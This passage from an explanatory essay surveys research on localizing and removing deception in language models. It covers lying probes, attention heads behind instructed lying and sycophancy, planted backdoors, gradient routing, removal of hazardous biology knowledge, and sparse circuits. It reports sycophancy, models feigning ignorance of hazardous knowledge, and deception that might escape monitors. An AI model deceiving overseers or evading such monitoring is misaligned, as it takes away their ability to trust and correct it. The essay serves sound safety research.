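Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. But the probe may instead have partly tracked how safe a reply seemed. In the hazardous-knowledge case, the dishonest reply is a denial, which may resemble a normal safe answer, while the honest reply admits to dangerous knowledge. Such a probe would therefore rank the two backwards. The researchers think the gap between their training data and the test situations probably contributed to the result.

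The table also complicates the finding that deception is easiest to read two-thirds of the way through a model. The deeper layer was better for detecting lies about the model itself and about the user's gender, but the earlier layer was much better for the hazardous multiple-choice questions. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths, so the best layer for each kind of lie could be at another depth.

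They also tried sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features chosen from a large set. On a 27B model, the ordinary linear probe averaged 0.50 across the four situations on the original activations and 0.48 on the sparse features. If superposition had been obscuring a clean deception feature, the sparse features should have raised the score. But an autoencoder only redescribes what a model has already computed, so this result doesn't show what would happen if developers trained the model itself to compute sparsely.

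Null-space projection also made little difference to the scores. For lies about the model itself, AUROC at the deeper layer fell from 0.84 to 0.82. Moustafa and colleagues take this as a sign that deception is partly distributed, but one local signal could produce a similar result, as the two-neuron example shows.

*Rift* and *Beyond Liars' Bench* would be easier to reconcile if models had both general and specific directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes this, and reports that intervening on the specific directions changed a model's behaviour more effectively than intervening on the general one. It suggests this may be because the general direction is only a mixture of the specific ones, which cause the behaviour. In that case, a probe could find a general deception direction in a model with no general deception mechanism.

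### Heads that control lying

Evidence for a compact mechanism comes from experiments that switch off parts of a model. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with an 8B model that has 1,024 attention heads. They gave it prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", using questions that it nearly always answered correctly when asked normally and nearly always lied about when told to. Then they searched for the heads whose removal reduced lying the most. With 12 heads switched off, the model gave false answers no more often than it did by honest mistake.

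They also found that the model prepared its lie at the few formatting markers that chat models process between the user's message and their reply. Around layer 10, these positions picked up the subject of the question, such as Australia. Around layers 11 and 12, they picked up the instruction to lie, and around layer 13 the position that produced the answer read out the result. Other experiments on instructed lying have found similarly small sets of heads. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) switched a model between lying and honesty by intervening on 46 heads, and *Representations in Motion* (2026) found the most influential heads in layers 13 to 15.

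In these experiments, the model gives false answers to questions it could have answered truthfully, which is closer to deception than any backdoor is. But the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, and blocking attention to words such as "lie" was enough to disrupt the behaviour. The 12 heads may therefore be the route by which that instruction affects the reply, in which case removing them would not affect the model's ability to invent a plausible falsehood. A model that deceived without being told to would not need this route.

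*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken belief. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve models by how strongly each responded to a user's false belief, and again by how strongly each responded to a false statement on its own. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. The models apparently used many of the same heads to detect the user's error as to detect other false statements, but still agreed with the user.

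When Pandey switched off the 13 shared heads in a 2B model, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging factual statements hardly changed. The heads had been suppressing sycophancy, so an overseer who found and deleted the heads most involved in it would have made the model more deceptive, even though the location was real and compact.

The choice of unit, heads or directions, matters here too. Pandey found that many of the same heads were active when a model agreed with an opinion that had no right answer, but that they wrote to a nearly perpendicular direction in the residual stream. Deleting the heads would affect both kinds of agreement, but removing one direction might affect only one. Instructed lying and sycophancy also shared 25% to 74% of their top heads across the seven models Pandey compared.

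### Backdoors that borrow existing parts

A backdoor allows a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly when the planted behaviour should occur. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words made the models switch from English to French, and another made them switch to German.

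The researchers wanted to know whether the backdoors had their own attention heads. They compared real triggers with similar fake ones and used activation patching to find the ten heads that mattered most for the switch. Then they found the ten heads that mattered most when an ordinary French or German passage led the model to continue in that language. They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of different heads on either list. For two lists of ten that share *X* heads, this is

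*J* = *X* / (20 − *X*)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared between three and six heads. In a model with 1,000 heads, two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, and fewer than one pair in 10,000 would share three or more. Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of sharing five heads by chance below one in a million. The most strongly shared head usually produced similar output whether a trigger or ordinary text had activated it.

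This makes the backdoor hard to remove without damaging the model's ordinary language ability. When the researchers switched off the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text both after a trigger and after ordinary German. The heads were responsible for German in general, much as neuron 5 in run A of the loan network also used the applicant's income. For French, switching off the heads made little difference in the two larger models. The researchers think this is because the models had been trained on so much French that they had other ways to produce it.

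Trigger recognition was not shared. It happened in the first quarter of the models' layers, before the language heads came into play, so a developer might be able to cut the connection between trigger recognition and the heads without changing the heads. It is also unsurprising that a backdoor for producing German uses the parts that normally produce German. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing parts or need their own.

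In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report much cleaner removal. They planted three kinds of backdoor in two 8B models. One made the model refuse ordinary requests, another made it comply with harmful ones, and the third made it misclassify news stories written in a poetic style. Only the third is much like deception, because the model misclassifies stories it would otherwise classify correctly.

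Their method attaches an on–off switch to every neuron and uses gradient descent to choose the settings for two versions of the network. The clean version must behave normally even when the trigger is present, while keeping as many neurons as possible. The backdoor version must produce the planted behaviour with as few neurons as possible. Across the two models and three backdoors, the clean version lost only 0.08–0.42% of the neurons, and the backdoors' success rate on triggered inputs fell from 86–100% to 0–15%. General abilities changed little. In one of the models, the misclassification backdoor was the hardest to remove and still worked on 30% of inputs from a different set of news stories.

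Yu and colleagues' figures don't establish their claim that the backdoor circuits are separate from the neurons behind ordinary abilities. The smallest networks they found that could run a backdoor alone contained between 1.2% and 8.9% of the neurons, far more than they had to delete to stop it. Almost all of those neurons were also in the clean version. In one model, for example, the network that could run the refusal backdoor alone contained about 1.7% of the neurons, and 1.70% of the neurons were in both that network and the clean version.

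This shows that the deletion stopped the backdoor without removing most of the circuit capable of running it. A relearning test would show how much of the backdoor was gone. The result doesn't establish that ordinary abilities depended on the shared neurons, because the clean version kept nearly every neuron, whether or not that neuron was needed.

The two sets of backdoors were also introduced at different stages. The language triggers were in the models' pre-training data, while Yu and colleagues added theirs to finished models with 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. A behaviour added late and quickly may well be easier to detach than one that develops alongside the model's other behaviours. Deception that emerged gradually during training would probably be more like the language triggers.

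### Refusal in small and large models

Refusing harmful requests is not deceptive, but it is a useful comparison because developers teach it through ordinary training. When Yu and colleagues removed 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons from one of their 8B models, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 96.9%. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points when they removed the refusal backdoor from the same model. Refusal depended on a small part of the model, but it was more entangled with other abilities than the backdoor was.

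Frank looked more closely at how such a circuit works in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One head partway through the network responded to sensitive content and helped trigger a series of later heads, which strengthened the tendency to refuse. Frank calls the first head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. The gate was hard to find because its direct contribution to the output was so small. In the 8B model, it ranked 292nd out of 1,152 heads by that measure, and Frank found it only by swapping activations between sensitive and harmless prompts.

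The abstract of the conference version of *How Alignment Routes* describes the gate and amplifier as single heads in smaller models and bands of heads across adjacent layers in larger ones. In the full paper, however, refusal didn't depend on one head even in a small 3.8B model. People judged 33 responses to harmful requests under each of several conditions. The unmodified model refused all 33. It still refused 32 with the gate switched off and 30 with five heads in the gate's layer switched off, but only 8 when Frank intervened on ten heads across several layers.

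Frank also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. Intervening on the most influential head always had less effect in the larger model. The effect was smaller by a factor of 1.3 in one family and by more than 50 in another, whose larger model had 72 billion parameters. Frank did not test the complete circuit in the larger models, so the evidence that single heads matter less there is stronger than the evidence for bands. Pandey found something similar for sycophancy. Switching off the shared heads had a clear effect in small models but not at 70 billion parameters, apparently because other parts of the larger model could do the same work.

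A behaviour could involve more heads in a larger model and still be just as localized, if it involves the same share of them. The ten heads in Frank's 3.8B model were 1.3% of its heads, close to the 1.2% that stopped the instructed lies in Huan and colleagues' experiment. In a model with 5,000 heads, the same share would be more than 60 heads. Overseers could still monitor or delete a group of that size, but a search that tests one head at a time might miss it.

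### How far the evidence supports Soares

Soares worried that a capable AI could assemble deception from general skills, leaving no dedicated part to find. The experiments on language triggers and sycophancy support a weaker version of this, in which unwanted behaviour relies on parts that also do legitimate work. The experiments on instructed lying seem to count against it, since switching off a small set of heads stopped the lies. But every behaviour that researchers stopped so easily had a definite cue, whether an instruction to lie, a trigger or a harmful request, while Soares's imaginary laboratory AI had none. Where researchers traced the route from the cue to the response, some of the compact parts detected the cue or passed it on.

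Deception without a cue has received much less attention. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models for it by asking whether a chain of contacts connected two people, with nothing in the prompt to encourage a false answer, and then asking an easier question about part of the same chain. A model that got the hard question wrong and the easy one right had contradicted something it apparently knew. Because an inconsistent model might only be guessing, the study also measured whether the errors consistently favoured one kind of answer. For most models, both measures rose as the questions became harder. However, a systematic weakness at long chains of reasoning might produce a similar pattern. The study also examined only the models' answers, so it gives no evidence about where in the network the errors arose.

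So no one has yet tested whether self-initiated deception has a location. Soares's argument would look much weaker if researchers found a small set of model parts whose removal stopped instructed, pressured and spontaneous lies without impairing honest uses of the same skills. Moustafa and colleagues' general probe failed, which makes such a discovery less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the same heads can write to different directions for different tasks.

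If developers use examples of instructed or triggered deception to train a model to localize deception in designated parameters, those parameters might learn only to recognize the cue. Deleting them would then leave in place the skills the model uses to deceive.

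## Sending a capability to chosen parameters and deleting it

With gradient routing, developers can train a small language model so that most of what it learns about biology ends up in one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, and then delete those parts. The resulting model knows about as little biology as one that never read the biology articles, and takes about as long to relearn it. The method's main tests on language models, from 2024 to 2026, remove knowledge of a subject, which is a stand-in for deception. Knowledge is easier to remove than deception in one important respect, because developers can usually tell which text teaches it.

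### How routing changes an update

Training uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how much each intermediate value affected it. Cloud and colleagues add a weight *α* to every connection in that calculation:

D(*v*) = Σ *α*(*v*,*u*) · D(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*

Here D(*v*) is the routed derivative of the loss with respect to a value *v*. The sum runs over every value *u* that the network computes directly from *v*, and D of the loss is 1. Setting every *α* to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, while setting an *α* to 0 stops the learning signal from passing back along that connection. Developers can choose different *α* values for each piece of data, so a document about viruses can update different parameters from a document about cooking. These values affect only the backward calculation, so they don't change how the network computes its output for either document.

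A layer with two units shows what this does. Suppose the input is 1, each unit multiplies it by its own weight, and the output is the sum of the two units. Both weights start at 1, so the output is 2. The target output is 10, and the loss is half the squared error. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 − 10 = −8, and it is also −8 with respect to each unit. With a learning rate of 0.25, ordinary training raises each weight by 2, to 3, and the output becomes 6.

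Suppose developers designate unit 1 for this behaviour and set *α* to 0 on the connection from unit 2 to the output. Unit 1's weight still rises to 3. Unit 2's derivative is 0 × −8 = 0, so its weight stays at 1 and the output becomes 4. If training continues until the output reaches 10, ordinary training ends with weights of 5 and 5, and routing ends with 9 and 1. Deleting unit 1 then leaves an output of 5 in the ordinary network and 1 in the routed network, the same amount unit 2 contributed before training.

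Programmers can do this with a stop-gradient operation, which passes a value forward unchanged but makes the backward calculation treat it as a constant. In the code that Cloud and colleagues give, each layer computes

output = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × stopgrad(activation)

For unit 2, with an activation of 1 and a mask of 0, this gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. A mask of 1 would give the same value but also let the gradient through. The extra computation is negligible compared with the matrix multiplications in each layer.

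### Expand, Route, Ablate

The first demonstrations, in 2024, were small. In one, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of these numbers and 5–9 to the second. A separate decoder given only the second half reconstructed 5–9 with an average error of 0.08, but 0–4 with 0.32. This split required a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small. Without the penalty, even a network trained only on 5–9 produced an encoding from which a decoder could reconstruct 0–4 equally well, presumably because both sets of digits are made of the same strokes.

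In another demonstration, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of a language model's residual stream. That coordinate also came to represent words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Shifting the coordinate by a fixed amount made the model write about California.

Expand, Route, Ablate is a procedure for removing a capability from a model. It was tested on a model with 28 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data.

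1. **Expand.** Add 64 new neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the tree stories, the new neurons learn normally, while the original neurons in those layers learn less or learn in reverse.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune the model very briefly on 64 of the other stories to repair the damage.

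A negative *α*, which went as low as −0.75, makes parameters learn in reverse. In the two-unit layer, that value would change unit 2's derivative from −8 to +6 and lower its weight from 1 to −0.5. Unit 2 would learn to oppose the behaviour, so after unit 1 was deleted, the network would look worse at the behaviour than one that had never trained on it. Cloud and colleagues worried that this opposition, rather than real removal, might explain their results. A preliminary check suggested otherwise. Compared with a model that had never seen the tree stories, theirs was better at predicting the words they had routed and worse at predicting the other words in those stories. Suppression of the routed words should have produced the opposite pattern.

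That comparison model came from data filtering, in which developers remove the unwanted text before training. Filtering sets the standard for removal because knowledge that never entered the weights cannot remain there. It also provides a baseline for relearning tests. A filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time, so a model that relearns it faster has probably kept some knowledge of it.

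When Cloud and colleagues labelled every tree story, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining on 64 of them. They also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which takes a finished model and pushes its activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. The RMU model initially did worst on the tree stories, but retraining undid most of the effect. When they labelled only some of the tree stories, routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, because the filtered model learned from every tree story they hadn't labelled.

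General performance fell considerably, in proportion to the amount of data routed, and the finished model wrote worse prose. In one of its stories, the heroine meets "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

An experiment on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, routed only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to designated neurons. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary educational text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). The increase became larger on biology only after brief retraining on ordinary text. After further retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

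### Why unlabelled examples can end up in the same place

The success with partial labels needs explaining, because the unlabelled tree stories updated every neuron. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to absorption, which they propose happens in three steps:

1. Routing the labelled examples creates features in the designated parameters that are useful for a wider range of examples.
2. These features also become active on related examples without labels, and reduce the model's errors on them.
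3. With less error left to correct, training does not build the same features elsewhere.

In the two-unit layer, an unlabelled example would raise unit 2's weight by 2 at the start of training, but by only 0.5 once routing had raised unit 1's weight to 7. Unit 2 therefore learns the unwanted behaviour mostly early in training, before unit 1 has learned much. If absorption works this way in real networks, presenting labelled examples first would help.

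The designated parameters also have to be active when the model trains on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an earlier design that gives each subject its own MLP and runs only one at a time. The unlabelled tree stories went through the general MLP, which learned about trees by itself. Deleting the tree MLP therefore didn't remove the model's knowledge of trees unless every tree story was labelled.

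### Measuring what leaks and how fast it returns

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and measured absorption more directly. Its version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), treats three kinds of training text differently. Text labelled as the unwanted subject runs through the whole network but updates only the designated parameters. Text confidently labelled as something else runs with the designated parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All remaining text trains the whole network normally.

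SGTM also applies its mask at a different point. It calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for parameters outside the designated set. Masking a neuron's activation, by contrast, protects the weights that feed into the neuron but not the weights that carry its value onwards. If the two-unit layer had an adjustable weight between unit 2 and the output, the labelled example would still change that weight. Masking activations also removes part of the gradient that earlier layers would otherwise receive.

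In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some of it unlabelled to see how much would leak into the rest of the network. Their measure of leakage starts from an ordinary model trained on all the English and a little Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens the ordinary model needs to match the SGTM model ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model saw

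When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the largest model saw 144 million unlabelled tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by definition.

Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. However, these models are all very small, and the larger ones also trained for longer. If leakage happens mainly before the designated parameters have learned much, longer training alone would reduce the leaked share.

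Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption by running new Spanish stories through a trained model without any masks and measuring the gradients. Relative to the size of the parameters, the gradients were mostly in the designated part, as absorption predicts. But in the rest of the network, Spanish and English produced gradients of similar size. The researchers suggest that the direction of those gradients may matter as much as their size.

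Their more realistic experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They gave each method a compute penalty, the share of training compute that an ordinary model could save and still do equally well. A 38% penalty means that the model performed like an ordinary one trained with 62% of the compute.

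| Method | Cost on neighbouring subjects | Cost on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |

The filters have negative losses on general knowledge, meaning they improved it, because they replaced the discarded articles with more text on other subjects. By the same measure, the loss on biology was 95–96% for the filters and 99% for SGTM. Relearning meant fine-tuning until the model predicted biology as well as one that had trained on everything. This took 13 million tokens for an RMU model and 92 million for SGTM, equal to about two thirds of all the biology text in the training data.

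By this test, SGTM removed biology about as completely as strict filtering did, but part of the effect may have been suppression. The SGTM model's loss on biology was higher than the strictly filtered model's. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the SGTM model's biology recovered faster at first, and then the two converged. This suggests that some biology knowledge was only suppressed and came back quickly, while the rest had to be learned.

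SGTM does not always collect a good knowledge of a subject in the designated parameters. The default model was already poor at biology before those parameters were deleted, with a compute penalty of 85%, because the masks had prevented much of the learning. A looser version learned biology much better, with a penalty of 30%, and deletion still raised the penalty to 88%. The difference hardly matters to overseers who only want to remove a capability, but those who want to monitor the designated parameters for signs of its use need the capability to be there.

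### Removable modules in larger models

Roland and colleagues tested a modular version, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each layer keeps a full-sized MLP, called the core, and gains a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject. The layer adds the outputs of the MLPs that are switched on. A batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but in the experiment with realistic subjects it updated the core only half the time. A random module sometimes runs on general text, which teaches the core to work whether the modules are on or off.

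The core therefore learns directly from some hazardous text. Deletion still works, which is consistent with the absorption account, because the module always runs during those updates and reduces the error left for the core to correct. Roland and colleagues say this account still needs direct investigation.

A model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On a small model trained on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and filtering scored 0.96. On deleted topics, GRAM scored 0.77 and filtering scored 0.78. After a relearning test, those scores were 0.86 and 0.87. The scores on deleted topics are high because predicting a children's story depends mostly on general English.

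The realistic subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In a model with 800 million parameters, GRAM again performed much like filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one without any of the subjects and one for each subject. GRAM needed one run, which used the same total compute as training an ordinary model. Each active module made the MLPs 10% larger.

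With complete labels, a simpler method did as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, then added a small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter, for each subject. GRAM's clearest advantage came when they labelled only half the training data. GRAM then scored 0.60 on deleted subjects, where lower is better, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. This comparison is more relevant to deception because complete labels for it are unlikely.

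As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those trained with GRAM or filtering fell further behind an ordinary model on the deleted subjects but stayed close to it on the others. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the trend is less certain at those sizes. Larger models also resisted relearning better, but the test always used about half a million tokens per subject, which was 1.3% of each subject's training text at 800 million parameters and about 0.2% at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test relatively easier to pass as the models grew. They expect that someone with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

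### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to move hazardous knowledge that a model has already learned. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. These models replace each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of the experts.

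In every layer, REX finds the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. It adds copies of them as new experts and weakens the originals. The model then trains on both kinds of text, and both update the router. Hazardous text otherwise updates only the new experts, while general text updates the original experts and cannot pass through the new ones. Extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them. Developers then delete the new experts and use RMU to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

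The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, and general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, they used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
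|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| New experts reattached for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| RMU on the original, without REX | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| RMU on the original, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 82.0% |

Deleting the new experts lowered the hazardous score by about 20 points, but roughly two thirds of the original model's advantage over guessing remained. The new experts contained relevant knowledge. In another model, deleting them lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 78.9%. But much of the knowledge remained in the original experts or in parts REX had not retrained, such as the attention heads.

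Jin and colleagues report that deletion lowers the score by 48.4 points. That figure is the difference between the cleaned-up model's score without the new experts (32.4%) and its score when they are put back (80.8%). It shows how much knowledge the new experts can supply, but not how much the model would lose from deletion alone, because RMU had already cleaned the rest of the model.

Fine-tuning then brought the score of the model without the new experts back to 63.0%, almost exactly where it had been before RMU. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so fine-tuning probably lifted RMU's suppression of the remaining knowledge rather than reteaching the model biology. A second model also recovered, scoring 64.3% before RMU and 64.6% after fine-tuning. A third had scored 70.2% before RMU and recovered only to 55.7%. Cybersecurity knowledge also recovered only partly.

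Reattaching the new experts during fine-tuning worked much better. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the router, which kept sending hazardous tokens to the new experts, so deleting those experts again removed most of the resulting updates. This method suits a developer who controls the whole process, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the deleted experts and can only fine-tune without them. The 63.0% may therefore be a better guide to what that person could recover.

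REX also damaged related knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in the three models' scores. These results support what gradient routing's developers had suspected, that a capability becomes hard to remove cleanly once training has ingrained it.

### What changes when the target is deception

In all these experiments, the labels came from something visible in the data, such as a word, a language, an article's topic or the archive that held a paper. Deception has no such marker, because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on what information the model has. To label deception, developers would also need to know what information the model had in each example.

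Developers would also have to decide whether to remove a capability or a disposition. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing that a behaviour requires, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether a model with that capability uses it. A security researcher and a criminal hacker have many of the same capabilities but different dispositions. Removing virology means removing a capability, but for deception developers would usually want to remove the disposition, because an honest assistant needs many of the capabilities that deception requires.

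Cloud and colleagues speculate that dispositions would be easy to localize even where capabilities overlap, but they expect problems after deletion. The rest of the network might have to act in situations that the deleted part used to handle, and its training would not ensure that it acted well. Further training could also bring the disposition back, because the capabilities behind it would remain. Routing experiments on a simple game and on reward hacking come closer to removing a disposition than the virology experiments do, but neither involved deception.

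REX suggests a way to reduce the second problem. Developers could keep the designated parameters attached through every stage of training and delete them only at the end. But in REX, the router could use the subject of the tokens to decide which ones to send to the new experts. The same approach would work for deception only if something in the network could distinguish deceptive episodes as reliably as the router distinguishes subjects.

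Absorption might also work less well for deception than for biology, because different kinds of lies may have much less in common than articles on related subjects. The Wikipedia experiment is encouraging because its label errors were not random. Much of the biology that escaped the labels was presumably in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and SGTM still learned less biology than the weakly filtered model, which was trained on the same articles. But a medical article about bacteria uses many of the same words as a biology article, so the designated parameters were probably active on both. In the experiments by Moustafa and colleagues, a probe trained on a general collection of lies ranked denials of hazardous knowledge as more honest than truthful answers. If the designated parameters similarly failed to respond to an unlabelled kind of deception, they would not reduce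 the error on it, and the rest of the network would learn it as if there had been no routing.

Filtering is also a weaker benchmark for deception than for virology. The network trained only on the digits 5–9 could still encode 0–4, because it had learned what the two sets have in common. Similarly, a language model that never saw a labelled lie could learn from honest text what people believe and how they come to believe it, and might need very little practice to deceive well. If a routed model matched a filtered one, that would show that routing had removed whatever the deceptive examples added, but the model might still be quite capable of deception.

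Researchers could use a relearning test to separate these possibilities. They could train one model with deceptive examples routed to designated parameters and another without those examples, delete the first model's designated parameters, and then teach both models to deceive. If the first model learned faster, part of its deceptive mechanism had probably survived the deletion. If both learned equally fast, their general skills would be enough to explain the relearning.

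Removing deception from a model that has already learned it would be more like REX, and the main concern would be any deception that remains outside the designated parameters. A monitor that reads only those parameters would miss it. Jin and colleagues could measure what remained with a multiple-choice exam, but overseers have no comparable exam for deception, and a model that still deceived might pass the tests they do have. An RMU cleanup could make the problem harder to notice, because it changes the activations on the examples it targets, and a probe fitted beforehand might stop working on them. Later fine-tuning on unrelated data could also restore the behaviour. Developers would therefore do better to begin routing before a model learns to deceive, though they would then have few real examples of its deception to label.

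## Training models to use few connections or few active units

Gradient routing needs labelled examples, and reliable labels for deception are scarce. Developers without labels can still limit how much of a network each behaviour uses, but they can't choose which part it uses. Models trained under such limits have much smaller circuits for simple tasks. In the test closest to deception, researchers planted a backdoor in a sparse component added to a language model, found the units responsible, and deleted them with little damage to the model's other abilities. But they knew the trigger, and someone auditing a model for hidden deception usually wouldn't know it.

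Training can limit a network's connections or its activity. As Leo Gao of OpenAI explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, so most pairs of units are not directly connected. Activation sparsity means that each unit is active only occasionally, however many connections it has.

### Keeping only the largest weights

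In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, for example, a table holding 0.9, −0.2, 0.1 and −1.4 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.4. Zeroed weights still received updates, so a connection could return if an update made its weight larger than one of those kept. The researchers tightened the limit gradually, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

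To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. They then pruned the model separately for each task:

1. Attach an on–off switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes.
2. Freeze each switched-off node at its average activation.
3. Adjust the switches to find the smallest set of nodes that still does the task to a fixed standard. The usual standard was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

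The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall loss. Deleting only a circuit from the sparse model severely reduced performance on the task.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, a "quote detector" neuron responds to both single and double marks, while a "quote type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the quote type from there to the end of the text, which makes the model more likely to produce the matching mark.

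The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may serve different tasks, so a small circuit isn't necessarily used for only one task. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the code the model was trained on.

Another circuit led the researchers to a failure they might not otherwise have looked for. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realized that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close too few brackets on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Overseers would like to predict deception in this way, from the mechanism, before seeing an example.

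Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models' capabilities, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Commenting on leogao's 2025 forum post about the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

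Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. They did not test deception, but they propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of situations, such as those involving deception, to save computation. Developers would still need a good collection of those situations.

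### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A small circuit helps overseers only if the model uses it. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on children's stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but also showed that pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use.

In one test, Drori pruned a model for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else. A commenter on Drori's post explained that many nodes in a large network have strong effects that cancel out, so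 a search over which nodes to switch off can produce almost any result.

Pruned circuits can also generalize differently from the full model. Drori used sentences in which the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", matched the first of two names. The pruning used only examples with one male and one female name, where a circuit that outputs the opposite of the second name's gender does as well as one that uses the first name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

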